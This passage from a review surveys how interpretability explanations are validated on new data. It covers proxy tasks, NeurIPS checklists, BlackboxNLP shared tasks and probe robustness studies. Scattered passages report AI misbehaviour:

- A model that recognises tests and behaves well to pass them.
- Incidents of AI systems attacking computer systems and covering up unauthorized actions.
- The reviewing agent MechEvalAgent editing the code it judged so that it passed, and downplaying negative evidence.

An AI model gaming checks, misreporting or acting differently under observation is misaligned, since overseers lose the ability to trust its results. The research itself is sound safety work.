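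The most reassuring result may be that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed the thresholds set in advance, because a procedure that passed everything would be worthless. The perfect scores should be interpreted with some care, because if the 160 tests were independent, a claim that fails 0.5% of the time would still pass all of them about 45% of the time.

The bigger limitation is compute. Training hundreds of Elman networks takes little, but nobody is going to train 300 new copies of a large language model to check one claim about it. Even Trott, who used some of the smallest language models available, had only 36 networks. Bugaud presents the framework as suitable for claims about populations of networks. Someone explaining a single large model could use the registered prediction and the frozen settings, but would have to hold out prompts or tasks instead of networks. Bugaud has also released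 the procedure as a checklist for mechanistic interpretability papers, along with software.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses a narrower problem that does arise with a single model. Researchers usually report one number for how well an explanation did, although they may have watched the results come in or steered the evaluation toward suspected failures. Asiaee's method gives statistical guarantees that remain valid under those conditions, provided the researcher first defines the score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated way of intervening. In tests on IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, some claims of high fidelity had statistical support, but some apparent differences between methods did not.

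Having to name the distribution is useful because many explanations don't state their scope. But the guarantee covers only that distribution. A researcher could certify a circuit on Wang and colleagues' 15 templates and still not know whether it holds on a sixteenth.

### Judging methods by proxy tasks

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for a different standard in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Three of the eight had also worked on *Open Problems*. The DeepMind team had been trying to reverse engineer networks completely, but was disappointed by its own and others' progress. It now works on problems that it thinks will affect whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, turns out well.

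The team calls a project's real goal its North Star. This goal usually concerns future models, so researchers can't measure progress on it directly and instead choose a proxy task they can measure on a current model. They start with the simplest methods and try complicated ones only if those fail.

Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In the company's usual tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Using just one contrasting pair of prompts, interpretability researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model, and SAEs, on which the field had spent years, did no better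 than this simple method.

By this standard, a method that works is good even if no one can correctly explain why it works. The Google DeepMind team's own experience suggests that testing explanations on shifted data still matters, though the standard seems to make it less important.

The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. It measured progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild a network's activations from a few features, and found architectures that did this better, but nobody could say what a given improvement meant in practice. The team had also predicted that a probe built from a few interpretable features would be more robust than an ordinary one, and so would generalise better to shifted data, but this turned out to be mostly false. The shifted-data test served as a proxy task, and the team learned more from it than from months of better reconstruction scores. Together with similarly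 poor results on other tasks, the result persuaded the team to give SAEs a lower priority, though it still thinks they are good for discovering things nobody was looking for.

The team also warns that researchers can fit a method too closely to a proxy task. A lie detector that only notices when a model writes that it ought to lie would score perfectly on a benchmark full of such statements, but would miss a model that deceives strategically without saying so. The team tells researchers to keep asking, "What happens when I test on a different distribution?" This is advice, as in *Open Problems*, and the team specifies no minimum test.

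The pragmatic standard still requires explanations. The team says that the hard part of suppressing a model's awareness of being tested is making sure that the change in behaviour isn't a side effect of the intervention. Subtracting a direction from a model's activations could make it behave worse just by disrupting it. To rule that out, researchers need to know what the direction represents, with some evidence that it represents the same thing outside the pair of prompts that produced it. The team accepts that a proxy task can be about understanding, and suggests finding a minimal change to a prompt that alters the model's behaviour in a way the researcher predicted, which tests an explanation on new data.

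### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly worked toward a full understanding of neural networks and now favours research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that models have become harder to monitor from outside. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also cites incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up unauthorized actions, and these incidents need to be explained.

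Monitoring and investigating a model require different things of an explanation. A monitor reads a model's activations while the model works and raises an alarm if it detects, for example, deception. Its developers build it from examples they already have, then run it on whatever users and other programs send, so it always faces shifted data in deployment, even if no one tested it on such data beforehand. Huang and colleagues' probes, for example, were the best method on questions about prices in dollars but did badly when the currency changed. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors of this kind. The turn to practical work therefore makes shifted-data tests more necessary for monitors than they were when the goal was to describe a circuit in GPT-2 small.

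When an investigator wants to know why a model did something on one occasion, the explanation need not hold for other inputs, so a broad test on shifted data would add little. The investigator needs to test the explanation on a few careful variations of the original case. For example, if investigators think a model attacked a system because its instructions mentioned a deadline, they can remove the deadline and run the model again. The demand for validation becomes broader once the developer retrains the model to remove the cause, because the developer is then assuming that the same cause operates elsewhere.

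One of Anthropic's newer tools shows how the two standards interact. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true descriptions. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers backed up these findings with other interpretability techniques and by varying the prompts. In a benchmark where AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool beat the baselines.

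*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that using a model to describe activations fails as both understanding and engineering. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description, and the model writing the descriptions can make things up. More generally, the post argues that a field that measures understanding and practical results separately will end up caring only about the results.

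The benchmark partly answers the claim about engineering, because the agents found planted problems more often with the tool than without it. It does less to address the worry about invented descriptions, because an auditor needs to know whether a particular description is right, even if most are. If the description is that the model thinks it is being tested, the auditor can remove the details that make the prompt look like a test and see whether both the description and the model's behaviour change.

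## What do conferences and reviewers ask for?

Conferences can make tests on new data a condition of publication, whereas research agendas can only recommend them. NeurIPS makes every author fill in a checklist about their experiments, which has questions about data splits and statistical significance but none about whether an explanation holds on inputs that weren't used to find it. Some competition organisers go further and score explanations on data that entrants can't see.

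### The NeurIPS checklist

The NeurIPS checklist dates from 2021, and its 2026 template has 16 questions on subjects from proofs to research ethics. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable and give a short justification. Before review, the organisers reject any paper that lacks a checklist. Reviewers treat the answers as one factor in their decision, but a "no" is generally not a reason to reject a paper.

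For item 6, authors state whether they have given all the training and test details readers need to understand the results. The examples are data splits, hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose and the network doesn't learn), how the researchers chose them, and the type of optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training). In April 2026, NeurIPS mentioned only training details in the guidance on its website.

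This wording suits researchers who train a model. Interpretability researchers usually study a model that somebody else trained, so they may have no optimizer to report. They find an explanation on some inputs and score it on the same inputs or others, which is similar to using a data split, but the item doesn't describe this kind of split.

Trott's study of attention heads in Pythia models answered "not applicable" to item 6 of the 2025 NeurIPS checklist because "No model training was performed." NeurIPS's guidance reserves that answer for papers without experiments, and Trott's paper has one. But the item's wording makes this an easy mistake, and Trott did describe the models and texts in the paper. A held-out split would probably have changed little, since the heads behaved very consistently across the ten stories. If a paper about a circuit gave the same answer, readers might not know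 whether the researchers found and scored the circuit on the same prompts.

Even a careful "yes" only means that the authors disclosed what they did. Researchers who used one set of prompts for everything could say so and satisfy the item. The disclosure would still help readers, who could then trust the score less.

Item 7 is about error bars or other evidence of statistical significance. NeurIPS gives detailed guidance on how to calculate and label them, but doesn't mention adjusting for the number of things tested. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the highest score that any of the 144 useless heads got by chance was 0.26, with a standard error of 0.1. An error bar of two standard errors would run from 0.06 to 0.46, which excludes zero. A paper could report this error bar correctly and answer "yes" even though the head does nothing.

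NeurIPS also asks authors to state which sources of variation their error bars cover, such as the train/test split or random initialization. Interpretability researchers could usefully include the choice of prompt templates. Otherwise, a circuit's score can have a tiny error bar because researchers averaged it over thousands of sentences built from the same few templates.

The first two items, on claims and limitations, come closer to the problem. Authors' claims must reflect how far the results "can be expected to generalize to other settings", and NeurIPS warns that reviewers will not look kindly on a "no" answer. When discussing limitations, authors should consider whether they tested their approach on only a few datasets. These items apply to explanations as well as to trained models, and a reviewer could cite them against a paper that describes 15 templates but makes claims about language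 in general. But authors can meet them by narrowing their claims, as they could with the rule that Räuker and colleagues proposed in 2022.

Older checklists had the same focus on trained models. *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* (2020) has an item for details of the training, validation and test splits for every dataset. The *Reproducibility Checklist* that the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) used for its 2021 conference has items for the number of training runs and the validation score that goes with each test score. The validation-score item would be easy to adapt to explanations, since a paper could report a circuit's score on the prompts used to discover it beside its score on new prompts.

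### What reviewers have to go on

Without a specific rule, individual reviewers decide whether a paper needs held-out or out-of-distribution tests. In its 2026 reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS tells them to consider whether a paper's claims are well supported and its methods appropriate. A reviewer who thinks a circuit should be tested on other templates can object on those grounds. However, the guidelines don't remind reviewers to consider such tests. They have separate advice for theory papers and for papers inspired by a practical use, but none for interpretability papers.

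Reviewers also have little time. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) cites an increase in NeurIPS submissions from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025, and adds that reviewers often lack the time or computing power to run code even when it is shared. A reviewer can ask for a test on new prompts after reading the paper, but would have to run the code to find out whether the explanation passes.

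Another way to enforce the norm is to publish follow-up studies that test earlier explanations on new data. NeurIPS has a category for negative results, but the finding must be surprising, and the authors must analyse it, not just report that an experiment failed. Someone who showed that a well-known circuit fails on a new template might struggle to meet that standard, particularly if reviewers already expected circuits to fail. The general category suits such studies better, since its reviewers should value new insights from evaluating existing methods as highly as new methods.

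Some venues have made room for such studies. EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, invites negative findings and attempts to reproduce earlier results, successful or not, in its 2026 *Call for Main Conference Papers*. BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on interpreting language models held alongside EMNLP, went further in 2025 by including how to know whether an explanation is faithful to the model in its list of topics (BlackboxNLP, 2025).

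In 2026 BlackboxNLP's organisers added a special track for papers of up to six pages that reproduce established interpretability results and test them further. Their *Call for Papers* (2026) explains that the "interpretability illusions" found in BERT and GPT-2 suggest that some findings may hold only for particular datasets or models. It encourages submissions that use random baselines, report effect sizes and "test generalization across datasets and model configurations". This is the most explicit request for tests on new data among these calls and guidelines, but it doesn't apply to ordinary papers for the same workshop.

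The organisers also describe this kind of work as "typically challenging to publish". They give no figures, but they have run the workshop for years and see many papers on the subject. If they are right, a researcher who suspects that a published explanation is too narrow has little reason to spend months checking.

Alongside the track, BlackboxNLP ran a reproducibility challenge in which participants tested a published paper of their choice. They could strengthen its baselines, remove parts of its method to see which ones mattered, change how it measured success, or try it on other models and tasks. The organisers welcomed negative results as evidence of where a claim stops holding. They also stressed that the aim was to enrich earlier work, not to question its validity, which may make the original researchers more willing to cooperate.

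### Hidden test data

A shared task is a competition in which research groups tackle the same problem and the organisers score them in the same way. The organisers can therefore build a held-out test into the scoring, and nobody has to remember to ask for it. BlackboxNLP did this in 2025 with the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, whose separate sets of data have these numbers of prompts:

| Task | Finding the explanation | Tuning the method | Public test | Private test |
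|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Multiple-choice questions about colours | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| School science questions, easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| School science questions, hard | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |

Entrants could download everything except the private test. To get a score on it, they had to upload their circuits for the organisers to run. The private test matters because an entrant could tune a circuit to the public test by trying many versions.

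The unseen names and objects in the private IOI prompts are a mild shift, probably a much easier test than the template changes that Wu and colleagues studied. A circuit that passes this test might still fail on a new sentence structure.

Faithfulness depends on the gap between a model's score for the right answer and its score for a particular wrong one. Suppose the gap is 4 points for the full model, −1 for the model with every component replaced, and 3 for a circuit. The circuit has then recovered 4 of the 5 points between the other two, so its faithfulness is 0.8. The organisers calculated this for circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the model. One of their two measures is roughly the average distance from a perfect faithfulness of 1, so lower is better.

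*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports ten methods from four teams. Randomly chosen circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75 on this distance measure. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the best earlier methods had reached 0.03 and the best entries reached 0.02, so the private test showed little difference between them.

One method traces whole paths through the network instead of single connections. It scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 on the same task in the larger Qwen-2.5 model, where random circuits scored 0.72. A researcher who had tried it only on GPT-2 small would have had no reason to expect its score on Qwen-2.5.

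Another team noticed that a connection's importance could be positive on some samples of prompts and negative on others, so it repeatedly resampled the discovery data and dropped connections whose sign kept changing. Arad and colleagues think this may make circuits behave more like the full model. The method's results were mostly strong, but on the multiple-choice task in Llama-3.1 it scored 0.45, worse than the 0.09 of a simple earlier method. The reason is unclear, since the team's method scored 0.08 and 0.07 on that task in two other models.

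In the second half of the shared task, entrants had to find where a model stores a particular piece of information, such as whether an addition involves carrying a one. They submitted a function that rewrites the model's activations in a more convenient form, and specified which of the resulting numbers were supposed to hold the information. The organisers then swapped those numbers between inputs and counted how often the answer changed as expected. One team's non-linear functions improved on the best earlier method by 8 to 12 percentage points in tests of Llama-3.1 on questions about cities.

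Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible functions can find almost any feature, including ones the model doesn't have. They compare this to probes that memorise their task, a problem Hewitt and Liang exposed in 2019 with random labels. Held-out data did not expose that problem and may not expose this one. The organisers call for more controls to check that a function locates the information rather than computing it.

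The same few researchers did much of this work. Dana Arad, Yonatan Belinkov and Aaron Mueller all worked on the benchmark and the shared task, and helped organise the 2026 workshop with its special track. The norm is well established in that group, but four teams are too few to show that the wider field has adopted it.

### Predicting failures on olympiad problems

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NeurIPS 2026 competition on predicting how models handle distribution shift. AIMO is the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems that solve hard school-level mathematics problems. Entrants in the proposed competition receive a problem, a model that solved it, and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still answer changed versions correctly.

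To produce those versions, mathematicians wrote a short program for each problem that calculates the answer from its inputs. For a geometry problem about a triangle, the organisers can then change the side lengths and use the program to get the new answer. They label a model as not robust on a problem if it fails most of the changed versions, and leave out cases that aren't clear-cut.

The organisers planned 150 problems for training and 30 for the final test, with half of each set previously unpublished. With at least eight models, that gives about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. Entrants submit programs that run on the organisers' computers without internet access. Entrants may not use additional labelled data for the kinds of change that appear in the final evaluation, and the number of submissions is limited.

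The 240 test cases are less informative than they sound because they come from only 30 problems. If all 240 were independent, a score of 69 per cent would be uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. If the eight cases from each problem tended to succeed or fail together, the uncertainty could approach 17 points. The organisers intend to calculate confidence intervals by resampling test examples, which would understate the uncertainty unless they resampled whole problems.

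The organisers tried two baselines on a sample, using one of the strongest models in the contest. A probe on the model's activations was right about 58 per cent of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was right about 69 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The probe beat guessing by about 8 points, barely more than the 7.5-point variation the organisers report.

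Entrants may use any signal, including the model's output probabilities, so the competition is a fair test of whether looking inside a model helps. But the winning entry need not explain anything, so a good score would not show that an entrant had understood how the model reasons. Li and colleagues had the same difficulty with their bracket models.

### Running the code

Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads mechanistic interpretability research, runs the code, and works through a 23-item checklist, which reviewers rarely have time to do. Nine items concern coherence, such as whether the results support the conclusions, and eleven concern reproducibility. The other three concern generalisation to a new model, generalisation to new data, and generalisation of the method itself.

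Bai and colleagues tried it on 30 research outputs: ten attempts by AI agents to replicate published work, ten answers by AI agents to open-ended questions, and ten code repositories that people had written to go with their papers. Three of the researchers also evaluated the outputs by hand with the same checklist, one person per output. To see how much running the code mattered, the team tested a version that read only the report and another that read the code without running it.

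| | Coherence | Reproducibility | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that failed at least one item | 80.0% | 93.3% | 10.0% |
| Agreement with people, running the code | 89.3% | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| Agreement, reading the code only | not reported | 57.2% | 20.0% |
| Agreement, reading the report only | 84.7% | 26.4% | 24.4% |

The 10 per cent is surprisingly low, given how often explanations have failed in dedicated tests on shifted data. One reason may be that the system sometimes made the test easy. On a new model, it might check only whether the early layers had a similar function, which the human judges considered too weak. The system and the judges also disagreed on about a fifth of the generalisation items, so the rate is approximate. AI agents produced 20 of the 30 outputs, so the figure is weak evidence about published papers.

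The low agreement without running the code is partly due to bias. Bai and colleagues found that the restricted versions marked too many outputs as failures, presumably because they could find no evidence of success. This suggests that a written report often doesn't contain enough to judge whether a finding transfers, though human reviewers who only read a paper may not make the same mistake.

Running a study's code can reveal which data a result is based on when the report doesn't say. An AI agent replicated a study of how GPT-2 predicts acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit and the full model. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 when it followed the stated instructions and used the whole dataset. The replicating agent had scored only the first 20 examples, which made the circuit look worse, and readers could not have known this from its report.

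The human evaluations took 2.2 hours on average, and often more than 3.35 hours for repositories written by people. At 3.35 hours each, someone reviewing five papers would need about 17 hours for these checks alone. MechEvalAgent usually took under half an hour for the AI agents' work and about an hour for the rest. It found 67 of the 87 problems people identified and 51 they had missed.

It also needs supervision. In early runs it sometimes edited the code it was judging so that it could award a pass, and it occasionally played down negative evidence. Bai and colleagues tightened its instructions and restricted its file access, but say it still sometimes changes code it has copied to rerun. They see it as a way to catch basic problems and leave questions of novelty and scope to people.

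### Guidelines for auditing explanations

Conflicting explanations can also pass peer review. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right, and that differences in their methods had made them impossible to compare.

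Lan and colleagues published their paper at ACL's main conference in July 2026. They list common pitfalls and a guideline for auditing each, and several of the guidelines involve new data:

- Against interpretability illusions, researchers should test an explanation on counterfactual inputs and "hold-out distributions".
- Against cherry-picking, they should evaluate on random or complete sets of data and report the cases that fail.
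- When using activation patching, they should try several distributions of prompts and record how the results change.
- When steering a model by adjusting its activations, they should use varied benchmarks, because the effect may weaken on shifted data.
- When claiming that an SAE feature represents a concept, they should check whether it also responds to examples of the concept that it might miss.

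This is close to what Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended after their 2021 study of BERT, but it now covers most of the field's main methods. The entry for probes is a partial exception because it recommends following up with interventions, whereas Sharkey and colleagues had called tests on shifted data essential. The general advice on illusions would still apply to probes.

The guidelines have no official force. Lan and colleagues present them as starting points and propose a public website where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms, and use that evidence to debate the guidelines. Much of this discussion already happens in blog posts, social media threads and private messages, where newcomers may never find it. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet recruited the users the website would need.

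Lan and colleagues also argue that practical success doesn't make guidelines unnecessary. When a method steers a model well, somebody still has to define what steering well means and check whether the benchmark resembles the situations in which people will use the model. If it doesn't, researchers need to test the method again on a benchmark that does.

Lan and colleagues don't want the guidelines to become a definitive test of a study's quality. They warn that passing a checklist can create a "false sense of rigor". A circuit paper could, for instance, meet the guideline on hold-out distributions by changing the names in an old template. Lan and colleagues also say that nobody should rely on an auditing system until researchers have tested and refined it.

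## How common was validation on new data by the mid-2020s?

Nobody seems to have counted how many interpretability papers test their explanations on held-out or shifted data. The closest study covers AI research in general. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to review 56,800 papers published at five leading AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. They recorded whether each of the 52,328 empirical papers described how its data were split. The share that did grew by about 2.2 percentage points a year up to 2018 and by about 0.4 points a year after that.

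Asking whether researchers stated their split would not separate good practice from bad in interpretability, because they could find and score a circuit on the same test split of a standard dataset and still have stated their split. Coakley and colleagues also gave no separate figure for interpretability.

The evidence must therefore come from smaller counts, most of which measured a close proxy for testing on new data. They show fairly clearly how often probes were tested on new data, but only roughly how often circuits were.

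### Explainable AI up to 2020

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, collected 606 papers published at 12 leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 312 introduced a method for explaining a model. About one in three of the 312 offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples where the explanation looks reasonable, and about one in five tested the method with users.

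These figures imply that at most about two thirds of the papers ran a systematic test on held-out inputs, since the rest showed only a few chosen examples. The real share could be much lower, because a paper that computed a score on the same images used to develop its method would not count as anecdotal. Nauta and colleagues sorted evaluations by the quality they measured, such as correctness or compactness, so their headline figures don't show where the data came from.

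Most of the 312 methods also explain single predictions, not how a model works in general. If a method produces a heat map for one photograph, researchers can test the method on new photographs, but not the heat map itself. The count stops in 2020, two years before Wang and colleagues published the IOI circuit, so it is best read as a baseline from the years when Lipton, Doshi-Velez and Kim were asking for better evaluation.

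### Sixteen papers on probes

The only count of tests on shifted data seems to come from research on probes that predict, from a language model's internal state, whether its answer is correct. Developers could use these probes to flag unreliable answers, but researchers have reported conflicting results about whether the probes still work on unfamiliar kinds of question. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the tests in 16 earlier papers, all from 2024 or later.

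Thirteen of the 16 papers, or 81 per cent, included a test on shifted data, and the other three included none. Counting the entries for the 13 gives these totals:

| What the researchers did | Papers, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Trained on several datasets and tested on one they had left out | 6 |
| Trained on a single dataset and tested on another for the same task | 6 |
| Trained only on datasets for other tasks | 8 |
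| Used at least three unfamiliar test sets | 12 |
| Went beyond synthetic data | 10 |
| Compared the probe with the model's own output probabilities | 7 |
| Compared it with a simple probe on a middle layer | 5 |
| Reported beating every baseline they tried on shifted data | 7 |

According to this table, six of the 13 papers (46 per cent) covered only one kind of shift, although the study's text gives the share as 54 per cent. None covered all three. No two papers used the same combination of unfamiliar datasets, so a reader can't tell whether one probe is more robust than another or just had an easier test.

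The choice of baseline also matters. A language model assigns a probability to every word it writes, and these probabilities can serve as a ready-made measure of confidence. A new probe might beat every other probe on shifted data and still do worse than this measure. Six of the 13 papers don't include this comparison.

Stacey and colleagues give a starting date for their list but no search procedure. People who study robustness probably know the papers on robustness best, which would push the 81 per cent up. Even if the 16 papers were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 57 to 93 per cent. The figure also covers only probes for correctness, which are meant to work on questions nobody has asked yet. Someone who builds a probe to find out which layer represents grammar has less reason to test it on other data.

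### How far the probes fell

Stacey and colleagues then ran their own tests, training over 2,000 probes. They kept the number of training examples at 1,800 and made the training data less and less similar to the test data. For tests on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, they trained a probe on other TriviaQA questions in the easiest setting. Next they used 200 examples from each of nine other datasets, a mixture of questions and summaries. Then they used only medical questions, then three datasets of summaries, and finally only summaries of chat conversations.

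To score a probe, they discarded the answers it trusted least and measured how much the average correctness of the remaining answers improved. A score of 1 means that the probe ranked the answers as well as possible, 0 means that it did no better than chance, and a negative score is worse than chance. These are averages over three datasets with short answers, for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Same dataset | Many other datasets | One other, same task | Several, different task | One, different task |
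|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Probe on attention patterns | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Probe combined with the model's confidence | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Average of seven probes | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Model's confidence alone | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

On familiar questions, the two best probes tie at 0.63 and beat the model's own confidence. On the mildest shift, one keeps about three quarters of its score and the other about a quarter. The combined method looks very robust on the mild shift but drops below chance under stronger shift. A researcher who ran only one kind of shifted-data test, as in about half of the 13 papers, could have reached very different conclusions about the combined method depending on the test.

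The model's confidence needs no training, so its score is the same in every column. On short answers, no probe matched it beyond the mild shift. On long answers, which were harder, the middle-layer probe scored 0.32 on familiar data and between 0.03 and 0.12 on shifted data, but the model's confidence was useless too, at −0.01.

Testing on held-out data from the same task also missed important differences between probes. Averaged over six models, a probe on the middle layer scored 0.59 on this data and a probe on the last layer, still a common choice in this literature, scored 0.55, a small gap. After training on a different task, they scored 0.20 and 0.05.

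The model still contains information about correctness on unfamiliar data, since a simple probe trained on that data finds it, but the activations seem to express it differently. This is a problem for treating a probe as an explanation ("this direction means that the answer is right"), because the direction apparently has that meaning only for some questions.

The size of the fall depends partly on how the answers are scored. Stacey and colleagues mainly used an automatic measure of factual agreement with a reference answer, and by that measure the middle-layer probe fell from 0.63 to 0.32 on the most distant setting. When a language model judged the answers instead, the probe fell less, from 0.68 to 0.45. They also warn that a change of task usually changes the subject, the difficulty and the length of the answers too, so their settings mix several kinds of change.

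### Claims that outrun the evidence

For circuits and SAE features there is no equivalent count. The closest studies compare what researchers claimed with the kind of experiment they ran.

For their 2026 position paper, Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 50 papers published from 2021 to 2026. They extracted 186 claims and placed each one on a ladder with three rungs. The lowest rung is association, such as showing that a probe can read sentiment from a layer, and the middle rung is intervention, such as showing that disabling a head changes the output. The top rung covers claims about what would have happened on a particular input if something inside the model had been different. They also placed words such as "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" on the top rung. They counted a gap when a claim's wording was on a higher rung than its experiment.

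Of the 185 scorable claims, 99 (53.5 per cent) had a gap. Most were one rung too high, typically because researchers had run activation patching and then written about "the circuit", which implies there is only one. Another 23 were two rungs too high, as when researchers wrote that a model "encodes" something because a probe had succeeded. The average rate was highest in papers on finding circuits, at 64 per cent, and lowest in applied papers, at 35 per cent. Claims in abstracts were no worse than claims elsewhere.

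Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did the original coding from written rules, and Joshi and colleagues had seven models classify every claim to see whether they agreed. Agreement on the gap was moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A check of 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections in 16 per cent, mostly about where in the paper a claim appeared. The rate drops to 47.0 per cent when not counting the 12 claims whose gap rests only on a conventional verb or the word "the". Joshi and colleagues describe the result as a measure of how readers could misread the wording, and ask people not to cite it as evidence that the findings are wrong.

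They describe generalising from a single distribution as a common pattern, but they don't say how many of the 99 gaps were of this type, and their ladder isn't designed to detect it. Suppose someone disables three heads, sees accuracy fall on one prompt template, and writes that "disabling these heads degrades performance". The experiment and the claim are both on the middle rung, so this doesn't count as a gap, although a reader may assume the result holds for other sentences. If someone tests a probe on five unfamiliar datasets and writes that the model "encodes" sentiment, the claim has the largest possible gap. The 53.5 per cent could therefore be higher or lower than the share of claims that nobody tested on new data.

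Lin and Liu (2026) applied a stricter standard in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, asking researchers to state the assumptions their causal claims depend on and test at least one. Disabling a head, for instance, shows how much the model relies on it only if no other head takes over. Lin and Liu chose ten papers, including the IOI study, a leading paper on automatic circuit discovery and two of Anthropic's best-known studies of SAE features. They found no test in any of the ten that could have falsified an assumption. Three papers had a partial test, which checked how sensitive a result was to the researchers' choices, and the other seven did not test their assumptions at all.

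Lin and Liu say that the ten papers can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. Only one person coded them, and the sample is tiny, as was Casper's check of four NeurIPS papers. Even if ten randomly chosen papers included no such test, that would be compatible with up to 26 per cent of papers in the field including one.

Lin and Liu's verdict on the IOI study is also debatable. Wang and colleagues' prediction about sentences that repeat both names could have turned out to be wrong. Their search for the worst removals of heads also came very close to testing whether the circuit is complete, an assumption Lin and Liu say the study left untested. Lin and Liu also say the circuit has ten heads, when it has 26.

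In a follow-up, two coders reviewed 30 papers and found no section devoted to assumptions in any of them. But they saw only each paper's title, abstract and a few basic details, and an abstract would rarely mention such a section even if the paper had one.

Specialists' impressions agree with these counts. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes most current mechanistic work as interpretations "tailored for a fixed task and model". The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* criticizes researchers for often reporting results on carefully selected examples or on samples from a narrow distribution. Neither gives a figure. Bai and colleagues' automated reviewer produced one, but mostly for work by AI agents.

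### Probes, neuron descriptions and circuits compared

Eight works from 2022 to 2025 show how much validation practices varied between subfields. Two are probe studies from Stacey and colleagues' list, one by Bürger and colleagues (2024) on detecting lies and one by Orgad and colleagues (2025) on errors. Bills and colleagues (2023) published an early method in which one language model describes the neurons of another. The other five are the IOI circuit, the simplified transformers of Friedman and colleagues, the SAE-based probes of Kantamneni and colleagues, Trott's attention heads, and the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues.

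| Work | What it explains or tests | Tests on new data or models |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | A circuit in GPT-2 small | New sentences from the discovery templates. Shifted inputs for some heads and for one prediction. A preliminary look at a larger model. |
| Friedman and colleagues, 2023 | Simplified versions of small transformers | Held-out strings, then shifted ones: new bracket patterns, deeper nesting and other programming languages. |
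| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | Written descriptions of neurons | Held-out text. |
| Bürger and colleagues, 2024 | Probes for lies | Shifted data: datasets left out of training, and other tasks. |
| Orgad and colleagues, 2025 | Probes for errors | Shifted data: other datasets for the same task, and other tasks. |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025 | Probes built on SAE features | Shifted data, on which the probes did badly. |
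| Trott, 2025 | Heads that attend to the previous token | Other models: 36 networks of four sizes. |
| Mueller and colleagues, 2025 | Methods for finding circuits | Held-out data, including a private test set. |

These examples were hand-picked, some of them because the study's purpose was to test on new data. Friedman and colleagues, for example, set out to find explanations that fail on shifted data. Without their study and the benchmark, the only circuit study left is the IOI one, which has no formal held-out split.

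Probe studies are the most consistent about validating on new data. A probe is a classifier, and researchers who train classifiers learn early to hold out some examples for testing. Hewitt and Liang did so in 2019 without needing to justify it. Most of the researchers on Stacey and colleagues' list went further and tested on shifted data.

Automated neuron descriptions have a similar built-in check, because they are usually scored on how well they predict activations on held-out text. Joshi and colleagues point out that a description can predict activations well without explaining what the feature does in the model, and that these scores can be high even for random structure.

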